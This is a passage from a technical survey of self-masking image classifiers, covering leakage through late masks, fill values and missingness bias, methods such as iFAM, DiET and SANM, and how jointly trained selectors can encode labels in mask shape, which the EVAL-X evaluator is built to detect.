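ViT-B is a mid-sized vision transformer, here pretrained without labels by a method called DINOv2. Its class token belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole image. Early masking does better in every row, but the 14-point gap in the second row overstates the effect of leakage between patches. The late mask in the formula covers only the patch tokens, so the class token can still pass background information to the classifier. When the classifier uses only patch tokens, the gap shrinks to 4.7 points.

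With a frozen ConvNeXt-B backbone, late masking reached 78.0% and early masking 80.1%, compared with 66.0% without a mask. Fine-tuning the backbone raised early masking by 7 points but late masking by less than half a point. This is probably because a backbone that receives the background during training learns to use it, and can pass background information to the positions that the mask leaves open.

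Moving the mask from after the last stage to after the second-to-last helped a little, raising accuracy from 77.2% to 81.2% for the small ConvNeXt and from 79.4% to 79.7% for the large one. Masking the input pixels instead raised it to 88.0% and 88.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the large model's gain.

Early masking did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs either. On the original CUB-200 test set, the fine-tuned ViT-B scored 91.4% with early masks and 89.4% without them.

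### Why early masks are hard to learn

Alshami and colleagues got the opposite result with the bottom-up version of AIM, which masks inside the backbone. The findings are compatible because Aniraj and colleagues started with good masks, whereas the bottom-up network computed its own from shallow features.

A poor early mask can sharply reduce accuracy. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, removed patches from the input of CLIP on eight datasets with spurious features. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 82.5% in relative terms on some datasets and fell by up to 100% on others. It fell when background patches matched the text description better than the object did, so the selection kept a lake, for example, and discarded the duck.

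Zawish and Davy propose a score that predicts, without labels, whether masking will help. The score's sign predicted the outcome with p = 0.035, the value that seven correct predictions out of eight would give. The result is promising, but the sample is small.

A selector needs to analyse the image in depth to choose well, but a strict mask must be applied before the predictor's analysis begins. One network can't easily do both in a single pass.

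### PDiscoFormer: finding parts in deep features

One way to build the selector is to have a transformer divide the object into parts. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) does this from class labels alone. The user chooses a number of parts, K, and the model learns K + 1 prototypes, with the extra one for the background. For a patch with deep feature vector z, the share assigned to prototype pₖ is

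aₖ = exp(−‖z − pₖ‖² + γₖ) / Σₗ exp(−‖z − pₗ‖² + γₗ)

where the γ terms are Gumbel noise. Suppose a patch has squared distances of 1 to the "head" prototype, 3 to "wing" and 4 to "background". Without noise, its shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model averages the patch features for each part, weighted by these shares, scores every foreground part with the same linear classifier and averages the scores. It discards the background vector, so this is a form of late masking with soft values.

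Labels alone don't guarantee sensible parts, so Aniraj and colleagues add several losses to shape them. These losses favor connected regions, parts that follow the object when the image is rotated or shifted, and patches that belong clearly to one part. During training, the model also drops whole parts at random so it can't rely on any single part.

Another loss requires some background in every image and favours placing it near the borders. Without this loss, the model treated the background as a part of the bird, and accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 88.7% to 83.6%. The model therefore focuses on the object partly because of a built-in assumption about how people frame photographs. AIM's loss doesn't include this assumption.

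The same paper reports what looks like a case of leakage. Aniraj and colleagues put an earlier part-finding method, PDiscoNet, on the same transformer backbone and trained it to identify 102 kinds of flowers. With four parts, its accuracy was 95.5%, but its foreground regions overlapped the true outlines of the flowers by only 2% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Leaves and stems are unlikely to identify that many species, so the backbone had probably moved information about the flowers into patches elsewhere in the image. PDiscoFormer's regions overlapped the flowers by 73%, and its accuracy was 99.5%.

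Better regions don't stop information from moving between patches before the model pools them. PDiscoFormer scores about 76% on Waterbird200, the same as an unmasked transformer with a frozen backbone.

### iFAM: a second network that receives only the selected patches

The same research group then combined a deep selector with an early mask in iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps). Their model page, *iFAM (cub-k8) Model Checkpoint*, describes a first stage that selects and a second stage that predicts.

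The selector, PDiscoFormer, processes the full image and assigns the patches to parts. Patches in any foreground part get a mask value of 1 and background patches get 0. The predictor is another vision transformer that starts again from the image but uses only the selected patches.

In a transformer, each token i collects information from every token j with a weight that depends on how well its query vector qᵢ matches the other token's key vector kⱼ. To exclude hidden tokens, the mask enters this weight directly. For a visible token i,

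aᵢⱼ = mⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ mₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Suppose a token on the duck's wing has match scores (the values of qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) of 2 with the head, 1 with itself and 2 with the lake. Without a mask, the weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. With the lake hidden, they become 0.73, 0.27 and exactly 0.

This rule applies in every layer, so information from the lake can't reach the wing's tokens by passing through other tokens. The predictor also ignores the hidden tokens' own outputs. The hidden patches drop out of the calculation, so nothing has to replace them. The selector still receives the whole photograph, so the mask itself can carry information about the background.

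Both stages train together, with a straight-through gradient connecting them, so the predictor's loss also improves the selector.

### Results on birds, pets, ImageNet and X-rays

On Waterbird200, iFAM scores 86.1% with four parts and 86.2% with eight or sixteen. That is about 10 points above PDiscoFormer and within 3 points of the early-masked classifier that used human outlines. Accuracy on ordinary CUB-200 images also rises, from about 89% to 90–91%.

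The remaining gap is probably due to differences in mask accuracy. On Waterbird200, iFAM's foreground regions overlap the birds' true outlines by only 64% to 70%, depending on the number of parts. The segmentation network's masks overlap them by roughly 85%, a figure converted from the score its developers report.

The comparison with PDiscoFormer is not fully controlled, because iFAM fine-tunes its whole second network while PDiscoFormer keeps most of its backbone frozen. An ablation with four parts helps separate the causes of any difference in results. MetaShift tests whether a model can tell cats from dogs when indoor and outdoor settings are misleading.

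| Version | CUB-200 | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| No second stage | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Frozen second stage | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| No classification loss in first stage | 88.9 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |

With its second stage frozen, the model still beats PDiscoFormer by almost 8 points on Waterbird200, so most of the gain comes from the masked second pass and not from fine-tuning.

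The part-shaping losses also help, raising iFAM's score on Waterbird200 from 80.2% to 84.2% when it uses one foreground part. Even 80.2% is higher than PDiscoFormer's score, so the classification losses alone can teach the selector a useful mask, though a worse one.

Soft masks let every patch keep some attention. If the lake in the example had a mask value of 0.1 instead of 0, its weight would be 0.07, which is enough to break the guarantee. Using soft masks instead of hard ones lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points on Waterbird200 and by 2.3 points on MetaShift. The MetaShift fall may be partly noise, because changing the rate at which the second stage drops parts moves that score between 82.0% and 88.6% with no clear trend. Hard masks are therefore justified more by what they guarantee about the explanation than by their accuracy.

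On the two-class version of Waterbirds, iFAM's worst-group accuracy is 97.0%, compared with 94.0% for the strongest baselines that don't use human outlines. AIM's best result is 92.7%, but the DINOv2 backbone gives iFAM a large advantage, since fine-tuning that backbone alone beats earlier methods designed to resist spurious features.

On ImageNet-9, iFAM has a background gap of 2.4 points, the smallest among the models compared, some of which are larger networks. DINOv2 pretraining doesn't explain the small gap, because ordinary transformers with that pretraining had larger gaps than standard convolutional networks.

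The harder test is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a drainage tube, so a visible tube predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the condition itself. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. In the worst group, PDiscoFormer scores 46.7% and iFAM 65.9%, although their average scores are almost identical, at 92.6% and 92.1%. A model trained with boxes that experts drew around the affected area reaches 72.0% in the worst group, and one trained with full outlines reaches 82.0%.

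### Removing a part by hand

An early mask also lets a user change what the predictor receives. If one of the discovered parts follows a spurious feature, the user can delete that part from the mask and rerun the second stage without retraining.

On MetaShift with eight parts, one part covered indoor furnishings, probably because the cats in the training images were often indoors. Deleting it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. On the X-rays, one part covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs rarely show but tubes often do. Deleting it raised the worst-group AUC by 1.4 points but lowered the average AUC by 1.5 points, so the part evidently also contained some useful information.

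A second intervention removes individual patches that fit their part badly. A log behind a bird may be assigned to the "wing" part because no other part fits better, but its features lie unusually far from the wing prototype. Setting a distance limit at the 97th percentile raised accuracy on Waterbird200 from 86.2% to 87.3% with sixteen parts, and by 0.5 to 0.7 points with fewer parts. On two-class Waterbirds, the same limit lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points.

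Combining both interventions, with a looser limit at the 99th percentile, gave these worst-group results:

| Model | MetaShift before | MetaShift after | X-rays before | X-rays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 75.5 | 76.8 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| iFAM | 78.8 | 83.0 | 65.9 | 69.0 |

We would expect this contrast from leakage. Deleting the furniture from a late mask removes its vector but leaves traces of it in the cat's vector, while deleting it from an early mask removes the furniture altogether.

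The gains are probably optimistic. The researchers deleted each part in turn and measured worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups. Without that information, a user would have to judge the parts by eye. Choosing the number of parts well also helped more than the repairs did. On MetaShift, iFAM with four parts scores 88.6% before any intervention, higher than with eight parts after repair.

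### The cost of two passes

For a 224-by-224 image, the iFAM paper estimates 17.5 GFLOPs for a standard ViT-B and 22.8 for iFAM, an increase of 30%. AIM adds between 2% and 16% to ConvNeXt-tiny. The iFAM estimate assumes that the second stage processes only about 60 of 196 tokens. Processing all of them would double the computation. The second stage has to do this during training, because the straight-through gradient depends on what effect showing a hidden patch would have had.

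Measured speeds don't yet include the saving. On one consumer graphics card, iFAM processes 43 bird images per second at 518 by 518 pixels, or 151 smaller images per second on MetaShift. Aniraj and colleagues reported 326 images per second for PDiscoFormer on the same type of card. A second pass would explain only about a twofold difference, so the measurements probably used different settings.

### What this implies for AIM

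iFAM's developers did not test Alshami and colleagues' model. (The "AIM" in iFAM's results tables is an unrelated method, a way of classifying from the frozen features of autoregressive image models.) Whether AIM's masks leak is therefore an inference from its design.

AIM is a late-masking model. The formula of Araujo and colleagues gives ConvNeXt-tiny, whose main filters are seven pixels wide, a receptive field of about 1,700 pixels for the 7-by-7 grid and 1,100 for the 14-by-14 grid. Every position in either grid can therefore draw on the whole photograph. The field for the 28-by-28 grid, which only AIM [1] uses, is 224 pixels wide, so positions near a corner miss much of the image. But AIM adds the coarser features to this grid before classifying, so those positions also receive information from the coarser grids' wider fields.

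How much background gets through a late mask is less certain. AIM's large accuracy gains on birds with swapped backgrounds show that a late mask can help a great deal. Frozen convolutional features also stay fairly local, judging by the 2-point gap between early and late masking on frozen ConvNeXt-B. AIM trains its ConvNeXt backbone at a very low learning rate, which might preserve this locality. But Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B at an even lower rate, and late masking still scored 8.6 points below early masking.

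Someone with a trained copy of AIM could measure the leakage by holding the mask fixed, swapping the background behind the closed cells, and recording how often the prediction changes.

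## What replaces the hidden pixels

Masking the input of a convolutional network requires a fill value, because the network's filters slide over a complete grid and cannot skip missing pixels. The network processes the fill like any other part of the image. If it was trained only on ordinary photographs, it has never processed one with black squares in it, and the squares themselves may change its output. If the probability of "duck" falls when someone blacks out the lake, the network may have relied on the lake, or the black patch itself may have lowered the probability.

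### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this confusion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it by removing 16-by-16 patches from ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. When a random half of each image was removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's stayed spread across the classes. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a partly hidden flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, whereas ViT-S predicted flatworm or sea slug.

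Lost evidence can't explain most of this, because ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports an even clearer sign. The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy as more patches are removed, in three different orders.

| Order of removal | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
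|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When the removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most important ones. Important patches tend to lie next to each other, so hiding them covers one large area, whereas scattered black squares can make the image resemble a crossword puzzle.

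Layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer, it erases the hidden positions and pads the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, so that the filters don't meet a sharp border. After the layer, a position counts as visible if any of its inputs was visible. The final average includes only visible positions. The network's weights stay the same, and ResNet-50 keeps an ImageNet accuracy above 70% with half of the patches masked.

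Missingness bias also spoils explanations. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, switches regions of an image off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top regions under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than random selections would. They then blacked out the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. LIME's choices changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as random choices did, and so did the masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search. But this test also hides pixels, so it suffers from the same bias. With black fill on an ordinary ResNet, it can measure the effect of the fill more than the quality of the explanation, so these results don't prove that the explanations were worthless.

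### Why dropping tokens helps, and where it may not

A transformer splits an image into tokens, and its layers accept any number of them. A program can therefore delete the tokens for the hidden region before the first attention layer and leave the other tokens' position codes unchanged, so nothing has to replace the missing patches. iFAM also requires no replacement, but it blocks attention to the hidden tokens instead of deleting them.

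The bias also depends on the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S, it showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when its tokens were deleted. Retraining both networks with half of the patches missing made ResNet-50 far more stable, while ViT-S hardly changed.

Later work on medical images is less reassuring about transformers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant tissue and leave the tumour visible. The paper measures this bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of predicted classes for masked and complete images. If a model calls half of the complete scans "tumour" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)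 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19.

On one of their three image collections, the figure was 0.170 for the unmodified transformer, and blocking attention to the hidden patches only lowered it to 0.150. Their own correction, MCal, reduced it to 0.009. MCal keeps the network frozen and passes its class scores z through a linear map, Wz + b, fitted so that the prediction for a masked image matches the one for the complete image.

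Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, since such a simple correction removes it. The bias measure alone is weak evidence for this, because it compares class totals and would miss errors that cancel out. But accuracy on masked images also rose at every level of masking they tried. The correction suits tasks with few classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, W and b would have about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases.

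### What each fill leaks or distorts

There is little agreement on which fill is neutral, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tests eleven simple ones, from a constant colour to shuffled pixels.

Setting hidden pixels to zero can make them black or grey. Programs usually subtract the dataset's average colour from an image before the network receives it, so zeroing pixels before that step makes them black, while zeroing them afterwards makes them grey. Grey does a little better in the table above. Either colour can resemble a feature of a class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out the object in each photograph, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse a black grouse, but a dark patch in the shape of sunglasses helped it reach the correct answer. Zero is a reasonable choice where it already means that nothing is there, as in the maps of faulty chips on silicon wafers in *Architecture-Aware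 Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026).

Blurring looks more natural but removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the class of completely blurred images, and ResNet-50 still showed some missingness bias. On the wafer maps, blurring smeared compact clusters of faults without erasing them, and filling hidden pixels with blur instead of zeros changed which networks had the best deletion scores. Blur is also a poor way to test whether a model relies on the lake to recognize the duck, since a blurred lake is still a broad blue surface.

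Filling the hidden pixels with any constant colour also reveals the mask. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier only on the masks that attribution methods had produced for CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They therefore replaced each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours were also hidden, they solved the equations for all the hidden pixels together.

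The new fill made evaluations far more consistent. A good attribution method should rank well whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first. The rankings from these two tests had a correlation of −0.01 with a constant fill and retrained classifiers, and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill probably works best for scattered pixels, because it turns a large hole into a smooth patch that a network could easily recognise.

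Inpainting uses a generative model to paint something plausible into the hole. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, justify it with a formula for the classifier's prediction when a region is unknown:

p(c | visible) = E[ p(c | visible, fill) ]

where the average is over fills that are likely given the visible pixels. Suppose the region behind a bird would be water 70% of the time and grass 30%, and the classifier gives "duck" 0.9 with water and 0.6 with grass. The prediction without the region is then 0.81. Chang and colleagues searched for small sufficient regions in 1,971 images, and the masks strayed outside the object's box least when an inpainter supplied the fill. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put inpainters into three existing attribution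 methods and report better localisation and deletion scores for all three.

However, an inpainter can paint the evidence back in. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's hidden snout, which a good inpainter will replace with another snout. Similarly, if the lake around a duck is hidden, an inpainter will probably paint water there again, and the classifier would then seem not to need the lake even if it does.

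Large holes are also hard to inpaint. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) steers the inpainter towards the classifier's second-choice class. It never fills more than half of the image, because beyond that the inpainter often adds a new object of that class, but self-masking classifiers often hide more than half. The choice of inpainter matters too. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) builds a version of LIME on the inpainter LaMa, but in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a study of seal detection, LaMa often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills.

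Deleting tokens removes their content, but the position codes of the remaining tokens still reveal the mask's shape. Deletion also works only on whole patches.

### Training on masked images

Researchers can train the classifier on masked images so that the fill becomes familiar, instead of looking for a harmless fill. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, LIME's explanations of it were clearly better than random ones. But they describe the retrained network and may not hold for the original.

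A network trained on a mask's colour can still use the mask's shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It handled grey well, but for classes such as sunglasses it still used the outline of the masked region.

Joint training includes this remedy from the start, because the predictor in a self-masking model learns with the model's own fill. Missingness bias should therefore be small in normal use, but it can return when someone tests the model with another fill. AIM sets deep features to zero, and its final classifier learns to handle the zeros, but its backbone trains only on complete photographs. If a tester covered the pixels outside AIM's mask and reran the whole network, a drop in confidence could come from the covering as easily as from lost evidence.

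### DiET: adapting a finished model

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) fine-tunes an existing classifier so that erasing unimportant pixels leaves its output unchanged. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) introduced it in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*. They fix a distribution Q of fills and define the explanation of a prediction f(x) as the smallest mask m for which

E[ ‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖₁ ] ≤ ε

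where q is a fill drawn from Q and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities. An ordinary network may need a large mask to meet this condition simply because the fill confuses it. One could search for a better Q. Bhalla and colleagues keep Q and change the network.

Write f_b for the original classifier, f_v for the adapted copy and x_m for the masked image. DiET alternates between two problems:

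minimise over m: ‖m‖₁ + λ₁ ‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_m)‖₁

minimise over the weights of f_v: ‖f_v(x) − f_v(x_m)‖₁ + λ₂ ‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁

Suppose f_b gives a photograph 0.9 for "duck" and 0.1 for "goose", and erasing the sky moves the copy's output to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term of the second problem is then 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The copy could remove this difference by also predicting 0.6 and 0.4 for the full photograph, but the other term would then rise from 0 to 0.6. Together, the two terms favour a copy that outputs 0.9 for "duck" with or without the sky.

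In the experiments, a single colour drawn at random from around the dataset's average replaces the hidden pixels. The algorithm starts with f_v equal to f_b and every mask fully open. It adjusts the masks until they converge, rounds them to zeros and ones, then updates f_v until it converges. It repeats this cycle several times and makes the masks smaller at each rounding, because rounding to the final size in one step makes training unstable. The masks have a lower resolution than the images, and reducing the resolution by a factor of 8 worked best.

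Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on ResNet-18 classifiers for three datasets. Hard MNIST places a handwritten digit on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. In the second dataset, every healthy chest X-ray has a faint patch of noise, and the classifier relied on it so completely that moving the patches to the pneumonia images cut accuracy from 100% to 0%. The third dataset contains photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour, and dark hair is correlated with glasses.

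The true region is known for the first two datasets, so Bhalla and colleagues could measure how much each explanation overlapped it.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradients | 0.117 | 0.017 |

FullGrad is another gradient-based method. Grad-CAM's score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the noise patch is tiny and Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. A B-cos network, which has its explanation built in, matched DiET's score on Hard MNIST (0.465) but did not train successfully on the X-rays.

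DiET also held up when Bhalla and colleagues started from classifiers they had trained to produce misleading gradients. On Hard MNIST, its overlap was 0.454, while Grad-CAM's fell to 0.040. The celebrity photographs have no known correct answer, but the masks for grey hair picked out wrinkles and bow ties, cues that nobody had planted.

Optimising the masks matters. When Bhalla and colleagues erased only pixels known to be irrelevant in Hard MNIST images, the output changed by 0.107 for the original network, 0.027 for DiET and 0.167 for a network trained with random masks. Training with random masks made the network more sensitive to irrelevant pixels, presumably because the masks often cover the digit and leave no evidence to learn from.

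DiET combines features of post-hoc methods and self-masking models. It starts with a trained classifier, needs no new labels and searches for a separate mask for each image, as a post-hoc method does. It also trains the classifier to work from what the mask leaves, as a self-masking model does. But the adapted network still predicts from the full image without using the mask, so DiET's explanations are not inherent in the strict sense. The adaptation does make the results of the sufficiency test trustworthy for that network.

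The masks are less certain to explain the original network as well. The two networks gave the same answer for at least 99.5% of images on all three datasets, but they may have done so for different reasons. If the original used a duck's head and wing together, DiET can train the copy to use the head alone, and the mask will then show only the head.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier adapted in this way yields the correct mask, but the proof assumes that the evidence has no such redundancy. By their definition, the correct mask also includes any cue that predicts the label, such as the lake in photos of ducks. DiET can therefore expose a spurious feature, as it did on the X-rays, but it isn't trained to remove one.

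### SANM: noise in place of the background

Spatial Attention Noise Masking (SANM), the model of Formby and colleagues, trains its mask and classifier together and hides pixels before the classifier processes them. The selector is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to gather context and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. It outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The fill is noise matched to the image:

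N = G × SD(x) + mean(x)

where G is Gaussian noise and SD(x) is the standard deviation of the image's pixels. The noise therefore has the photograph's own brightness and contrast, which shifts the input less than a black patch would.

A ResNet-18 then classifies the masked image and the complete image in separate passes with the same weights. Training minimises the sum of five equally weighted losses. Two are the classification losses for the two passes, and a third penalises differences between the ResNet's internal summaries of the two images. The other two are the penalties on the distribution and smoothness of the mask values.

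The user gets two predictions per image, with these accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Plain ResNet-18 | SANM, complete image | SANM, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

Masking costs 2.2 points on ImageNet and 8.4 on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

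Formby and colleagues also swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs for scenes such as deserts and cities. The plain network scored 57.23%, while SANM scored 57.31% on complete images and 59.97% on masked ones, so the gain evidently comes from the mask rather than the extra training. The gain is modest, perhaps because the masks hide less than intended, with an average value of about 0.5 when the target distribution has a mean of 0.29. On ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs chosen to fool classifiers, masking raised accuracy only from 1.98% to 2.09%.

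Formby and colleagues computed insertion and deletion scores on 500 ImageNet images, filling hidden pixels with the matched noise and using SANM's predictions for complete images. The masks scored 57.46 on insertion, against 57.20 for Occlusion maps of the same classifier, which is practically a tie. On deletion, where lower is better, the masks scored 16.01 against 18.66. This result favours the masks more clearly, but Occlusion was the only other method tested, and the classifier had trained with this same kind of noise.

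The ablation on CIFAR-100 shows what each loss contributes:

| Training losses | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, masked | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.06 |
| No sparsity loss | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.35 |
| No smoothness loss | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.88 |
| No consistency loss | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.16 |
| No masked classification loss | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.61 |

Without the sparsity loss, the mask hides almost none of the image, the two accuracies become equal, and the insertion score falls sharply. Formby and colleagues write that the smoothness loss improves accuracy as well as the masks, but both accuracies are slightly higher without it.

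### Does SANM give causal explanations?

Formby and colleagues call their masks causal explanations and most post-hoc maps merely correlational. They argue that the classifier makes its masked prediction from the masked image alone, so the visible region must be sufficient for that prediction. They caution that the mask doesn't show everything that contributed.

Post-hoc methods such as occlusion and RISE also run causal experiments, since they change the input and record the effect. The contrast between them and SANM is therefore overstated. SANM's advantage is that its classifier has trained on altered inputs, so missingness bias is less likely to distort the result.

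Sufficiency also holds only for the prediction made from the masked image. Someone who uses the more accurate prediction from the complete image has only a post-hoc explanation for it. Formby and colleagues suggest checking whether the two predictions agree. Disagreement shows that something outside the mask mattered, but the predictions can agree even when they rest on different evidence.

Even the masked prediction can depend on the hidden pixels, because the noise that replaces them takes its mean from the whole photograph. Suppose a bird with a brightness of 0.2 fills a fifth of the frame. If the background is a lake with a brightness of 0.6, the noise averages 0.52. If it is a forest with a brightness of 0.3, the noise averages 0.28. The classifier can therefore distinguish a bright background from a dark one even if the mask hides all of it.

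Soft mask values let through more, because at a value of 0.1, a tenth of the original signal remains under the noise. Averaging over a block of 32 by 32 pixels shrinks the noise by a factor of 32, to about 0.03 standard deviations. The mask would reduce a one-standard-deviation difference in the background's brightness to 0.1, which would still stand out clearly against that noise. Nobody has measured whether SANM's classifier uses either leak. Computing the noise from the visible pixels alone would stop the first, and rounding the mask to zeros and ones would stop the second.

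Formby and colleagues state two limits of their method. The penalties assume that the evidence is a distinct object, so the method suits textures and diffuse patterns less well. Many medical scans also have large black borders, and the mask can meet its sparsity target by hiding them. On the ultrasound images, the mask often kept most of the scan itself, so the small loss of accuracy there (0.56 points) is little evidence that SANM can classify an ultrasound scan from a small part of it.

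## How a mask can mislead

A selector processes the whole image before choosing which pixels to show, so its choice can carry information about the hidden pixels. Early masking and a harmless fill value don't prevent this, because the predictor can usually infer the mask's shape and position from the masked image. In label encoding, the selector uses the mask to pass its predicted class to the predictor, so the prediction can be correct even if the visible pixels have nothing to do with the class.

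### A code made of single pixels

Suppose a model has to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels and may show only one pixel of each. The selector works out the digit from the full image and opens pixel number k of the top row for digit k, so it opens pixel 3 for a 3 and pixel 7 for a 7. These pixels are black in every image because the digits never reach the edge. The predictor ignores the pixel's value and reads the digit off its position. (The fill value has to differ from black, so that the open pixel stands out.)

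This model is as accurate as its selector and incurs almost no size penalty, but its explanation is a black dot in the margin. A person would notice that something was wrong, but might not if the selector used ten positions near the centre, where the dot would often land on the digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training rewards such codes. For images with D pixels and K classes, their lemma assumes that the image fully determines the label, K is no larger than D, and the penalty grows with every open pixel. Under these assumptions, the best solution to the joint objective opens at most one pixel per image.

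The proof counts masks. With at most n open pixels, the number of different masks is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i pixels out of D. For n = 1 the sum is D + 1, which is enough to give every class its own mask. The selector can therefore classify the image itself and the predictor can look up the class, with no loss of accuracy. A solution that opens more pixels pays a larger penalty and can't predict any better.

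A second lemma extends this to uncertain labels. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 307,721 masks with at most two open pixels. That is enough to transmit finely graded probabilities, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9.

### EVAL-X: an evaluator that cannot learn the code

The lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may never find. To check whether a trained model uses a code, Jethani and colleagues built a separate classifier, EVAL-X. It trains on the true labels with random masks, which give each pixel an even chance of being hidden. The shape of a random mask contains no information about the class, so EVAL-X can learn only from the pixels' values. After training, it classifies images through the selector's masks. If it is much less accurate than the model's own predictor, that suggests a code.

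Training the evaluator on the selector's own masks, as the ROAR test does, would make its scores unreliable. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that such an evaluator can learn the code too and give it a high score.

Jethani and colleagues tested four models on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. BASE-X is a jointly trained model built as a control, and REAL-X is their proposed remedy. For each method, they used the smallest masks that kept accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a classifier with access to the whole image.

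| Model | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing from the same pixel. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

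EVAL-X has a weakness with very small masks. It trains on masks chosen by coin flips, which leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so it practically never sees an image with one visible pixel. This hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. For INVASE and BASE-X, part of the drop may come from unfamiliar masks rather than from a code. On synthetic data with only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X scored slightly lower than these models, by at most 0.027 in AUC, but such a small problem is an easy test.

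Another experiment compared the models on detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using masks made of coarse blocks. It used 5,000 X-rays for training and 600 for validation and testing. About half of the patients had the condition, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE was 52.3% accurate under EVAL-X. Even with coarse blocks, these models could therefore predict well from masks that contained little usable evidence.

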